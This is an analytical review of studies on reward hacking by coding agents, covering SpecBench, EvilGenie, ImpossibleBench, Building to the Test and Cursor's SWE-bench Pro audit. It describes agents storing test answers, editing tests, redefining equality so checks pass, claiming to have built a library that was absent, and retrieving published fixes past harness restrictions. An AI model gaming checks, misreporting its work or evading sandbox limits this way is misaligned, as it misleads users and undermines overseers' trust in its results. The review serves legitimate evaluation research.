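The SQL result fits this account, though 26 points amount to only about three of the 11 held-out tests. A larger problem is that the experiment changed both of the scores used to calculate the gap. Harder visible tests can lower the visible score, which shrinks the gap even if the program has not improved. If a database passed 100% of the original visible tests, 74% of an enlarged visible suite and 65% of the held-out tests, switching to the enlarged suite would reduce its gap from 35 to 9 points with no change to the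 code. The held-out score is the better measure here because the held-out tests stayed the same throughout.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the C compiler gap grew because the agent struggled to meet the conflicting demands of a larger set of tests. But an agent that struggles should do worse on the visible tests too, which would tend to narrow the gap, yet it widened by 25 points. Another possible explanation is that one more agent used a lookup table. The lookup table's gap was 87 points larger than that of the real compiler from the same run, so one more such agent in a set of four runs would raise the average gap by about 22 points.

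### A compiler that accepted invalid programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler to see whether a gap would appear in software that had taken far more effort to build. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the compiler for two weeks, at a cost of almost $20,000. The finished compiler could compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code.

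On the SpecBench task, Claude's compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. AIDE runs on the same task had a median gap of 55 points. Nearly all of the gap for Claude's compiler came from programs that a C compiler should reject. One defined a function with two inputs and called it with three, and another defined the same variable twice. GCC reports an error for both, but Claude's compiler accepted them.

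The size of the problem becomes clearer when the held-out tests are split into groups:

- 88 tests combine features of the language;
- 150 tests come from GCC's "torture" suite, a large collection of difficult C programs;
- 61 tests contain invalid programs that the compiler must reject.

A score of 83.3% means the compiler failed 50 of the 299 tests. Zhao and colleagues report that it passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs. If this figure covers all 238 of those tests, the compiler failed at most seven of them and at least 43 of the 61 tests with invalid programs. The gap was thus less than one point for valid programs and very large for invalid ones.

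The compiler fails to reject some bad code because the agents worked towards a high score on the torture suite, which checks that correct programs produce correct results but not that incorrect programs produce errors. Whether the compiler rejected bad code made no difference to the score. Carlini had warned in his own report that the tests must be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

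These failures occur because rejecting invalid code is a separate task that the visible tests leave out, whereas the SQL database's failures come from combining features that work separately. About a fifth of the held-out tests for the C compiler therefore measure something other than what SpecBench's general design describes. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that held-out tests should cover any use the specification implies, and few programmers would dispute that a C compiler has to report errors.

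The torture tests create the opposite problem, because they may make the gap look too small. Carlini's agents used the torture suite while they worked, and half of SpecBench's held-out tests for this task come from it, so those tests were not really held out for this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150 of them, it passed only 99 of the other 149 (66%), and the gap on tests that were new to it was about 31 points instead of 14.5.

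SpecBench presents Carlini's compiler project as an example of careful human guidance. It describes continuous supervision and a compiler of 186,000 lines that passes the entire torture suite. Carlini describes agents that worked without active human intervention and a compiler of 100,000 lines with a 99% pass rate. He said Claude would keep improving the compiler after he published his report, which may explain the differences in length and pass rate. The disagreement over supervision is harder to resolve. Carlini guided the project mainly through its tests, by writing them, watching for recurring mistakes and adding new tests to catch those mistakes.

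For the same reason, the comparison with the AIDE runs cannot show how much human guidance helps. Carlini spent about twelve times as much on one compiler as Zhao and colleagues spent on all 516 of their Claude Code runs, so any advantage may come from the larger budget.

### An earlier study of programs that ran faster

The same team had already looked for this kind of gap in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of agents that try to make programs faster or more efficient. The agents tried to raise a public score over 100 steps of tree search. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but a private one did not.

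The study took tasks from two existing benchmarks. KernelBench supplied 43 *GPU kernels*, which are small programs that perform calculations on graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. ALE-Bench supplied ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. For these problems, the public score covered a few examples of each and the private score covered the full set.

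| Model | Public gain without private gain, KernelBench | Public gain without private gain, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest on KernelBench and the lowest on ALE-Bench. The results on ten ALE-Bench problems varied considerably between runs, so the order there is uncertain. Even so, the two benchmarks together give no evidence that one of these models is generally more prone to the problem than the others.

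The KernelBench figures probably overstate how often the agents did something wrong, because a faster kernel may barely speed up training as a whole. If a kernel takes up 5% of the training time and an agent makes it twice as fast, training takes 97.5% as long as before, a speedup of about 2.6%. A little timing noise could hide that gain, and the study would then count a good kernel as reward hacking. The study also counted kernels that failed in the full training run, which have a more serious fault. Its overall rate of 73.8% combines both kinds.

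The gap between public and private success rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. This agrees with SpecBench's finding that longer searches do not solve the problem. Here too, though, the easy improvements may have come first, and later gains may have been too small to show up in the full system.

The researchers also tested a remedy called *retrospection*. After some steps, the model reviewed the search history and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, later steps received a warning. Across the three models, the rate on KernelBench was 78.5% without reviews. It dropped to 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of being followed by a review, but was 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance. Nothing about the method explains why only the 15% setting should work, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

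Reviews after every new best public score lowered the rate on KernelBench to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%. Asking a model to check itself may therefore help on one kind of task and hurt on another.

### Errors in the totals, and a lack of replications

Some of SpecBench's published totals are inconsistent. The benchmark supposedly has 30 tasks, but the list contains 31. Adding up the tests in the list gives 1,733 visible and 2,749 held-out tests, whereas the stated totals are 1,779 and 2,783. The figures for the experiments do not add up either:

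| | Sum over the three agents | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,912 | 2,046 |
| Computing time | 2,556 hours | 2,739 hours |
| Cost | $33,458 | $38,904 |

The missing 134 runs may belong to an agent or a set of trials that the table leaves out. The discrepancies do not change any individual program's score or the significance of the lookup table, but they make averages over all runs harder to trust, because readers cannot tell exactly which runs were included.

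The SpecBench team has published the software, which should allow others to check the results. It has also published the held-out tests and reference programs, which creates the same risks of contamination and lookup as with SWE-bench and will make a small gap in a later model harder to interpret.

So far, other researchers have mostly cited SpecBench without repeating its experiments. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, describes SpecBench as the work closest to its own setting. The *SWE-Marathon* paper recommends combining several kinds of checks, including tests, comparisons with a reference program and audits, instead of relying on one test suite.

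*EvilGenie* (2025) suggests that hidden tests miss some cheating. It gave agents shorter programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while a language model that read the code detected cheating well in clear cases.

In *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested*, agents had to build a software library. They could run a checker as they worked but could not read its source code. Their scores were nearly perfect, but many had put the behaviour that the checker looked for into a throwaway demonstration program, and the library was unused or missing. The checker was accurate about what it tested, but it did not test whether the library existed.

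## Does failing the hidden tests mean that an agent cheated?

Zhao and colleagues call the gap between an agent's scores on the visible and held-out tests the "reward hacking gap", and treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. But they also write that the SQL database, which passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, was not deliberate hacking. These claims are consistent only if an agent can game tests without intending to.

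Calling a failure cheating affects how people try to fix it. An agent that exploits tests needs closer supervision or different training incentives, but watching for cheating would not help an agent that fails because it cannot design a database. That agent needs more skill or better feedback.

### From a gap to an accusation

SpecBench's argument has four steps:

1. The held-out tests add no requirement to the specification.
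2. Software that meets the specification therefore passes both suites.
3. A program with a positive gap fails at least one held-out test, so it does not meet the specification.
4. The agent that wrote it therefore gamed the visible tests.

Whether the tests add no requirement depends on how carefully they were written. SpecBench's reference programs pass both suites, but the tests might still reject other correct programs. *EvilGenie* gives an example from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The task is to find positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive integer n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1, M = 1 works with any A, but the test accepts only A = 20250126 with M = 1, so an honest program will almost certainly fail it.

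If the tests are sound, a gap shows that the software breaks its specification, but not that the agent gamed anything. Suppose one agent plans for queries that combine JOIN and GROUP BY but makes a mistake in the code that tracks column names. Another looks only at the visible tests and writes the minimum that will pass them. Both databases could end up with the same gap. A gap favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and here we would expect it under both.

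In extreme cases, the size of the gap between visible and hidden test scores helps show whether an agent cheated. A program that only looks up stored answers should fail nearly every new test, whereas a half-working program should pass some. For gaps in between, it is hard to tell from the scores how the agent worked.

Claude's C Compiler is a counterexample from SpecBench. Its agents worked towards GCC's torture tests, not SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap cannot have come from gaming the visible tests.

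### The case for the broader word

A user who sees a page of passed tests and installs the database will be misled whether the agent cut corners or did its best. Zhao and colleagues also describe the gap as a measure of how much visible results overstate a program's quality. This is reasonable to measure, and it can be done without knowing the agent's motives.

The standard examples of reward hacking do not involve motives either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. *EvilGenie* describes GenProg, which repairs code by evolving it and keeping the variants that do best on tests. When its task was to sort a list, GenProg returned an empty list, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. An evolutionary algorithm has no intentions,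 so a definition of reward hacking that required intent would exclude some of the best-known cases.

However, the boat and the empty list scored well without advancing the intended goal, while most of the SQL database's visible passes came from code that does join tables or group records. That code is part of what the user asked for, even though the rest is missing. The broader use of "reward hacking", which does not require intent, is defensible, but an unfinished program alone should not qualify.

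### A definition that compares two programs

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking mathematically. Their definition concerns a *proxy*, the measure that someone optimises, and a true objective. It compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy score of policy π and J₂(π) for its average true score. The pair of measures is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

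- J₁(π) < J₁(π′)
- J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. This makes the pair of proxy and owner's goal hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no change of plan raises the proxy while lowering the number of clean rooms, so the proxy is safe to optimise even though it leaves out the kitchen.

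This definition does not describe the gap that Zhao and colleagues measure, although they write that the gap directly instantiates it, with the visible pass rate as the proxy and the held-out pass rate as the true objective. The definition compares two policies on each measure, whereas the gap is the difference between a single program's two pass rates. Suppose an agent improves a program from 60% to 90% on the visible tests and from 50% to 70% on the held-out tests. The gap doubles from 10 to 20 points, but both scores have gone up, so there is no reversal.

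In SpecBench, when AIDE chose the lookup table over the real compiler, the visible score rose and the held-out score fell to zero. If we treat each program as a policy, these two prove that the visible suite is hackable.

That proof is less damning than it may seem, because almost any test suite is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues showed that if every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, two measures can be unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one of them never varies. The compiler run is interesting because a search actually did what the definition requires only to be possible.

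*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that a definition should also state how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalizes the resulting definition. Hacking occurs when the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a reference policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

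Whether a program counts as hacking under this definition depends on the baseline, so anyone who applies the definition to coding agents has to state which baseline they are using. The lookup table counts as hacking when the baseline is the real compiler that preceded it, because the table is worse. The SQL database is better than the skeleton of empty functions the agent started from, so it doesn't count as hacking against that baseline, but it would if the baseline were a good programmer's database.

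### What reviewers found behind the gaps

*EvilGenie* compared gaps with other signs of cheating. Its agents worked on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder that held the problem, the agent's solution, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The agents could edit all of these files. The researchers had removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and did not tell the agents. They then compared three methods of detection:

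- checking whether a solution passed every visible test but failed a held-out one;
- checking whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files;
- asking a language model to read the problem and the solution and judge whether the agent had cheated.

A person reviewed the flagged cases. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They treated nine problems as ambiguous, because the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem. In total, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The published tables allow a breakdown by cause:

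| Cause of the held-out failure | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as stored answers | 2 | 5 |
| A rule of thumb that works for only some inputs | 3 | 0 |
| A correct method that was too slow | 3 | 0 |
| A missed unusual case | 1 | 0 |

On the clear problems, only two of the nine failures came from reward hacking. The sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 3% to 60%, but it still shows that honest mistakes can produce the same pattern of scores as hacking. On the ambiguous problems, all five failures were reward hacks, but an agent that stores the one answer the grader will accept is not obviously doing anything wrong.

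The held-out tests also missed cases. Claude Code stored answers on three clear problems, but on two of them it also failed some visible tests, so those solutions did not match the expected pattern. Three of its solutions passed every test using a rule of thumb that was not correct in general.

The language models did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every known case of cheating and wrongly flagged one honest solution. This result is partly circular, because the reviewers mostly assumed that a solution was honest if no method had flagged it. A trick that fooled all the judges and passed the tests would probably not be counted. The comparison also rests on only 12 confirmed cases. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two cases and wrongly flagged two honest solutions.

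Changes to the test files were a poor guide to the quality of the code. Gemini CLI deleted the test script five times, always after its solution had passed. It edited the script once before the final test run, but that solution was correct too. Such edits are evidence about an agent's conduct, but judging the program still requires a separate check.

SpecBench's gaps probably include a larger share of failures without cheating than *EvilGenie*'s, because SpecBench makes its held-out tests harder by combining features. *EvilGenie* drew its held-out tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones.

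### Tests that no compliant program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ruled out honest success by altering the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench so that the tests contradicted the specification. In one version, they changed a single expected value, so a function that should return 2 for some input had to return 3. In the other, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the function had to return both values for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the gold patch failed the altered tests.

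The agents could read and edit the tests. They were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant the agent had disobeyed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

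- editing the tests;
- recognising a particular test and returning the answer it expects;
- counting calls, so that the same input gives different results each time;
- changing what "equal" means, so that a comparison always succeeds.

In one case, GPT-5 replaced an error code with an object that counted as equal to any text. Lack of skill doesn't explain this well, because building such an object takes some skill and its only use is to pass contradictory tests. The models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier. If agents cheated mainly because tasks were too hard for them, they would probably have cheated more on the harder ones.

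However, an agent that passes a contradictory test may still leave good code behind if it does so by correcting the test. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, mostly passed the contradictory SWE-bench tests by editing them. This broke an explicit instruction, but *EvilGenie* argues that without that instruction, the user might want the correction.

GPT-5's rate on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest. When Zhong and colleagues let agents hand a faulty SWE-bench task back to a human, GPT-5's rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. GPT-5 could therefore often recognise the conflict, and whether it took a shortcut depended on what else the instructions allowed. Claude Opus 4.1 handed tasks back much less often.

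Even here, intent is sometimes unclear. One task was to stop Django from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated value. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and a language-model judge accepted the justification. Such judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, so the good results in *EvilGenie* may not carry over to larger programs.

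These rates also do not measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work, because most real tasks have an honest solution, and an agent that finds it does not need a shortcut.

### A perfect score for an unused library

The tests were correct in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), the experiment in which agents put the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program. The agents had to take an interactive table written for React, a framework for building web pages, and rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, a competing framework. The original program served as the specification, so an agent could settle any doubt about the intended behaviour by running it.

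A set of 222 tests operated the table in a browser. Agents with access to the tests could see which failed, so the tests count as visible even though their code was hidden. The experiment had three conditions: no access to the tests, access with a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal, and access without that warning. GitHub's Copilot CLI ran three times in each condition with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

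| | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demonstration bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no access | 3 | 165–189 | 0 |
| Claude, access | 6 | 222 | 2 |
| GPT, no access | 3 | 148–173 | 0 |
| GPT, access | 6 | 161–222 | 5 |

The researchers inspected the code for selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the table by keyboard. They then disabled parts of the library and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run whose demonstration did use its library.

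Ma and colleagues call this behaviour "building to the test" and distinguish it from both cheating and reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and their code was hidden. The distinction from reward hacking is doubtful, because the definition by Skalse and colleagues requires only that the proxy can rise while the true objective falls, even if the proxy isn't faulty. One GPT run without access to the tests produced a working library and passed 173 tests, while another with access passed 221 but contained no library at all. If the goal is a reusable library, the second run scored higher but did worse on the true objective, as with the lookup table.

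The experiment also helps to separate unwillingness from inability, at least for Claude. In four of its six runs with access, Claude passed all 222 tests with a library that the demonstration used throughout, so inability does not explain its two failures. GPT never passed all the tests with a fully used library. Its only fully used library in the access conditions scored 161, in a run where GPT never ran the tests. GPT may have neglected the library because the tests did not reward it, or it may have been unable to make a complete library pass everything.

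The agents' own statements do not establish whether they cheated. In one run, a GPT agent said it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds like a deliberate choice. It then claimed to have built a complete library, which did not exist. Ma and colleagues take the first statement as evidence of a lack of integrity and the second as a sign that the agent did not notice that its claims did not match its code. The study shows that this happens, but three runs per condition are too few to establish how common it is.

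### Shortcuts that leave no gap

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, treats reward hacking as a special kind of *false positive*, meaning that the tests accept work that does not solve the task. An ordinary false positive arises because the tests check too little, whereas reward hacking requires the agent to actively exploit a weakness. On this view, the SQL database's perfect score on the visible tests is an ordinary false positive, and the lookup table's score is a hack.

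The team used an automated review to classify what one of its models did on SWE-bench-like training tasks. It divided seven suspicious behaviours into five that use openings in the test environment and two that involve looking for the answer elsewhere. The model solved 60.0% of the tasks overall.

| Behaviour | Group | Share of runs | Tasks solved in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | Environment | 21.1% | 56.6% |
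| Tampering with the tests | Environment | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading software | Environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | Environment | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | Environment | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | Outside search | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | Outside search | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Runs that showed any of the five environment behaviours succeeded less often than average. The Qwen team attributes this to its earlier work to close these loopholes, but agents may also try to exploit them when they are already stuck. The correlations with success are all weak, and the table does not compare runs on the same task.

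A retrieved fix may be entirely correct, in which case it passes both the visible and the held-out tests, and the gap between the two scores is zero. Zhao and colleagues write that a gap of zero indicates no hacking, but that isn't true for this kind of shortcut, which can be detected only from a record of the agent's actions.

The Qwen team used such records during training and penalised runs that a monitor flagged. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, passes with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, which on its own would make the model look worse. Since the same monitor was used for the penalties and the final count, some of the apparent improvement could come from shortcuts that it did not recognise.

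### What evidence each label needs

A failed held-out test is compatible with at least four explanations, and each of them predicts something else that an evaluator can check.

| Label | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exploit | The code takes a route that cannot serve the task, and the log or instructions show that the agent knew this | The code attempts a general solution |
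| Overfitting | Held-out results get worse as the agent adjusts its code to the visible tests | The same failures occur without access to those tests |
| Partial ability | The agent still fails when it gets a direct request and tests for the missing behaviour | It succeeds once it gets them |
| Ambiguous request | Competent programmers read the request differently, or a valid solution fails the tests | A clearer request makes no difference |

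The labels can overlap. An agent may start storing answers because it cannot write the program, as Codex perhaps did when its real compiler stalled at 53%. The lookup table still counts as an exploit, because a compiler that recognises only the test programs is useless for compiling anything else.

An agent's own test runs can provide evidence of what it knew. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 misses by coding agents. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test output already included a test that its work later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test showed a failure. These agents had a warning in their output before they handed over their work, but calling them dishonest would also require knowing whether they told the user about it.

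Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite for the SQL database. If the held-out scores rose afterward, that would show that the agents had the ability but no reason to use it. The smaller gap alone does not show this.

Claude's C Compiler accepted invalid programs, possibly because the request was incomplete, the agents lacked feedback, or they lacked the skill. An evaluator could find out by asking the same agents to make the compiler reject invalid code, first with written instructions alone and then with a few example tests. If the agents succeeded with the instructions alone, the original request was probably incomplete. If they succeeded only after getting the tests, they had probably lacked feedback. If they failed both times, a lack of skill would be the best explanation.

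## How much of a public benchmark score comes from finding the published answer?

A fix copied from a project's later code leaves no gap between results on the visible tests and the held-out tests, so measuring how much copying adds to a score requires other methods. The agent may have found the fix while working, or the model may have remembered it from training.

### Splitting a score into two parts

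Write s for the share of tasks an agent passes, h for the share it solves as intended and k for the share it passes by a shortcut. Every pass is one or the other:

- s = h + k

For two agents A and B, the difference in score is therefore

- s(A) − s(B) = [h(A) − h(B)] + [k(A) − k(B)]

If the agents are tied, the left side is zero and h(A) − h(B) = k(B) − k(A). Whatever lead A has in intended solutions, B has the same lead in shortcuts. The numbers in this table are invented:

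| Pair | Agent | Score | Solved as intended | Passed by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | A | 80% | 75% | 5% |
| Tie | B | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Reversal | C | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Reversal | D | 82% | 60% | 22% |

A and B look equal on the leaderboard, but A solves 15 points more of the tasks as intended. D scores 6 points higher than C, but 18 points more of its score comes from shortcuts, so it solves 12 points fewer of the tasks as intended.

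The score alone is not enough to estimate k. Someone has to read the run logs, or block the shortcuts and rerun the benchmark.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did both and published the results in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI agent that audited 731 runs, equal to the number of public tasks, of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting. The auditor read each task and the full log of the model's actions without knowing whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

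Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. It replaced each project's version history with a single snapshot of the starting code and blocked network access except to package registries, the sites where programs download libraries.

| Agent | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

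Each drop has a standard error of 2 to 2.5 points across 731 tasks, so chance does not explain the drops. Opus's lead over Composer grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because problems with public benchmarks support its advice to use benchmarks made from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study. Datacurve, which ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) covered a few weeks earlier, also has its own benchmark to promote.

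Anthropic's published score for this model on SWE-bench Pro is 69.2%, not 87.1%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's system card. That is lower than even Cursor's strict result, so Anthropic must have tested under different conditions, and the 63% cannot be applied to its score.

### What the percentages are shares of

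The 63% is a share of the tasks Opus passed. It passed 87.1% of 731 tasks, or about 637, and 63% of those is about 401. So about 55 points of its 87.1-point score came from tasks that involved retrieval.

Jain also gives two figures as shares of all 731 runs, including failures. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the project's version history in 9%. These come to 417 and 66 runs. If no run did both, 483 runs retrieved a fix and about 82 of them still failed. If every run that used the history also used the web, 417 runs retrieved a fix and only 16 of them failed.

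Whether retrieval appears to have helped depends on the overlap. With no overlap, runs that retrieved a fix succeeded 83% of the time and other runs 95%. With full overlap, the rates are 96% and 75%. These rates would not isolate the effect of retrieval, since agents may look for a fix mostly when a task is hard or mostly when the fix is easy to find.

Jain reports no check of the auditor against human reviewers. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model judges missed much of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks. Retrieval of a published answer should be easier to spot, though, because the log contains the search and the page it returned.

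### Fifty-five points retrieved, fourteen points lost

Closing the channels lowered Opus's score by 14 points. The drop would have been about 55 points if Opus could pass those 401 tasks only by retrieving the fix, so it could apparently have solved most of them without retrieval.

Opus earned 32.2 points without retrieval. If it solved all of those tasks again in the strict harness and none that it had failed before, the remaining 40.8 points of its strict score must come from tasks on which it had earlier retrieved the fix. It would then have solved 74% of those tasks in the strict harness.

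That estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The auditor was right.** Every mistake changes the 55 points.
- **The strict harness closed the channels.** If a fix was still reachable, or the model remembered it, the agent may have passed the task without working out a solution.
- **The strict harness removed nothing else of value.** Blocking the web also removes documentation, so some of the 14 points may be losses that have nothing to do with copying.
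- **The same tasks would succeed twice.** In practice, results vary from run to run.

Without the last assumption, the worst case is that Opus solved every task it had failed before, which adds 12.9 points from elsewhere. That still leaves 27.9 points from the retrieved tasks, or 51% of them. If the auditor's count is right, at least a narrow majority is certain, and three quarters is a reasonable guess.

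Anthropic got a similar result on a small scale with Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions. Anthropic's checks flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct.

The k in the formula can therefore mean either the points an agent earned through the shortcut, which is 55 for Opus, or the points it loses without the shortcut, which is 14. Subtracting 55 points would leave Opus with 32.2%, far below the 54.0% that Composer scored in the strict harness. That figure would not measure Opus's ability, because a retrieved fix is no evidence either way about whether the agent could have written one. The score with the channels closed is better for comparing abilities.

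### Are newer models worse?

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. Each row below uses the highest effort setting tested for that model.

| Agent | Standard | Strict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
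| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

Jain concludes that this behaviour is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. The three Opus versions fit that pattern, but he acknowledges that the two GPT models don't. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the strict score by 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared under strict scoring.

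Composer and GPT-5.4 are nearly tied in the standard harness, but GPT-5.4 leads by 3.6 points in the strict one. Composer goes from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness to 4.5 points behind in the strict one. With 300 tasks, the standard error of such differences is about 3.5 points, so neither new ranking is reliable, although the results resemble the hypothetical tie and reversal.

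### A reversal too large for chance

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a study from Amazon's cloud division. They noticed that the public SWE-bench Pro images, the packaged computer environments in which agents work, still contained changes that the projects had made after the bug. They ran each model five times on the images as released and compared the results with runs on images from which they had removed only the later changes. The internet was off in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of leaving those changes in the images.

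| Model | Later history reachable | Later history removed | Points lost | Tasks solved after opening the exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 0.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

Qwen3-Coder Next was 1.3 points ahead of GPT-5.2 when the history was reachable and 12.5 points behind when it was not. The 12.5-point gap is more than four standard errors. Opus 4.6 also fell, from just above GPT-5.2 to more than 5 points below it.

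The last two columns are related, but a model can lose more or fewer points than the percentage of tasks on which it opened the exact fix. GPT-5.4 opened the fix on 5.3% of tasks and lost only 3.3 points, presumably because it could solve some of those tasks without it. Opus 4.6 lost more points than its percentage of opened fixes. The count of opened fixes is a lower limit on how often a model saw the repair, since it leaves out neighbouring changes that contain or reveal it.

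Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points here, but under 1 point in Cursor's test, which also blocked internet access. The prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models work better when told to make many tool calls, such as 50 or more, and an agent that keeps exploring is more likely to come across the history. Jain observed that retrieval attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working. The share of a model's score that comes from shortcuts is therefore not fixed, so a figure from one test can't be subtracted from the model's scores on others.

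Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to consult the version history before every edit. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8%. Under ordinary instructions, it had scored 51.4% with the later history present and 49.7% with it removed. The difference was small because the model seldom looked at the history, though it could exploit the history when told to look.

Training can teach a model to look for the published answer. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the company's Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%, ahead of much larger models. The staff became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly. They found that the agent had learned to find the reference solution in later repository history included in the task images.

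### Closing the channels

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit that tracks model performance, saw agents use both the history and the network in its own runs. CAIS describes its safeguards in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Before the agent starts, CAIS replaces the project's original history with a new one that has a single entry, and blocks the addresses of GitHub, where the fixes are published. It restores the original history only for grading.

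CAIS warns that these measures may not be comprehensive and that more powerful models may find other ways around them. A list of blocked sites covers only the sites someone thought to include. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent found a copy of a benchmark page that showed the hidden tests and the gold patch. Cursor's approach is stricter because it blocks everything except approved sites, but a package registry can hold a later release of the project under repair. *The Verification Horizon* lists package archives among the places where agents look for fixes.

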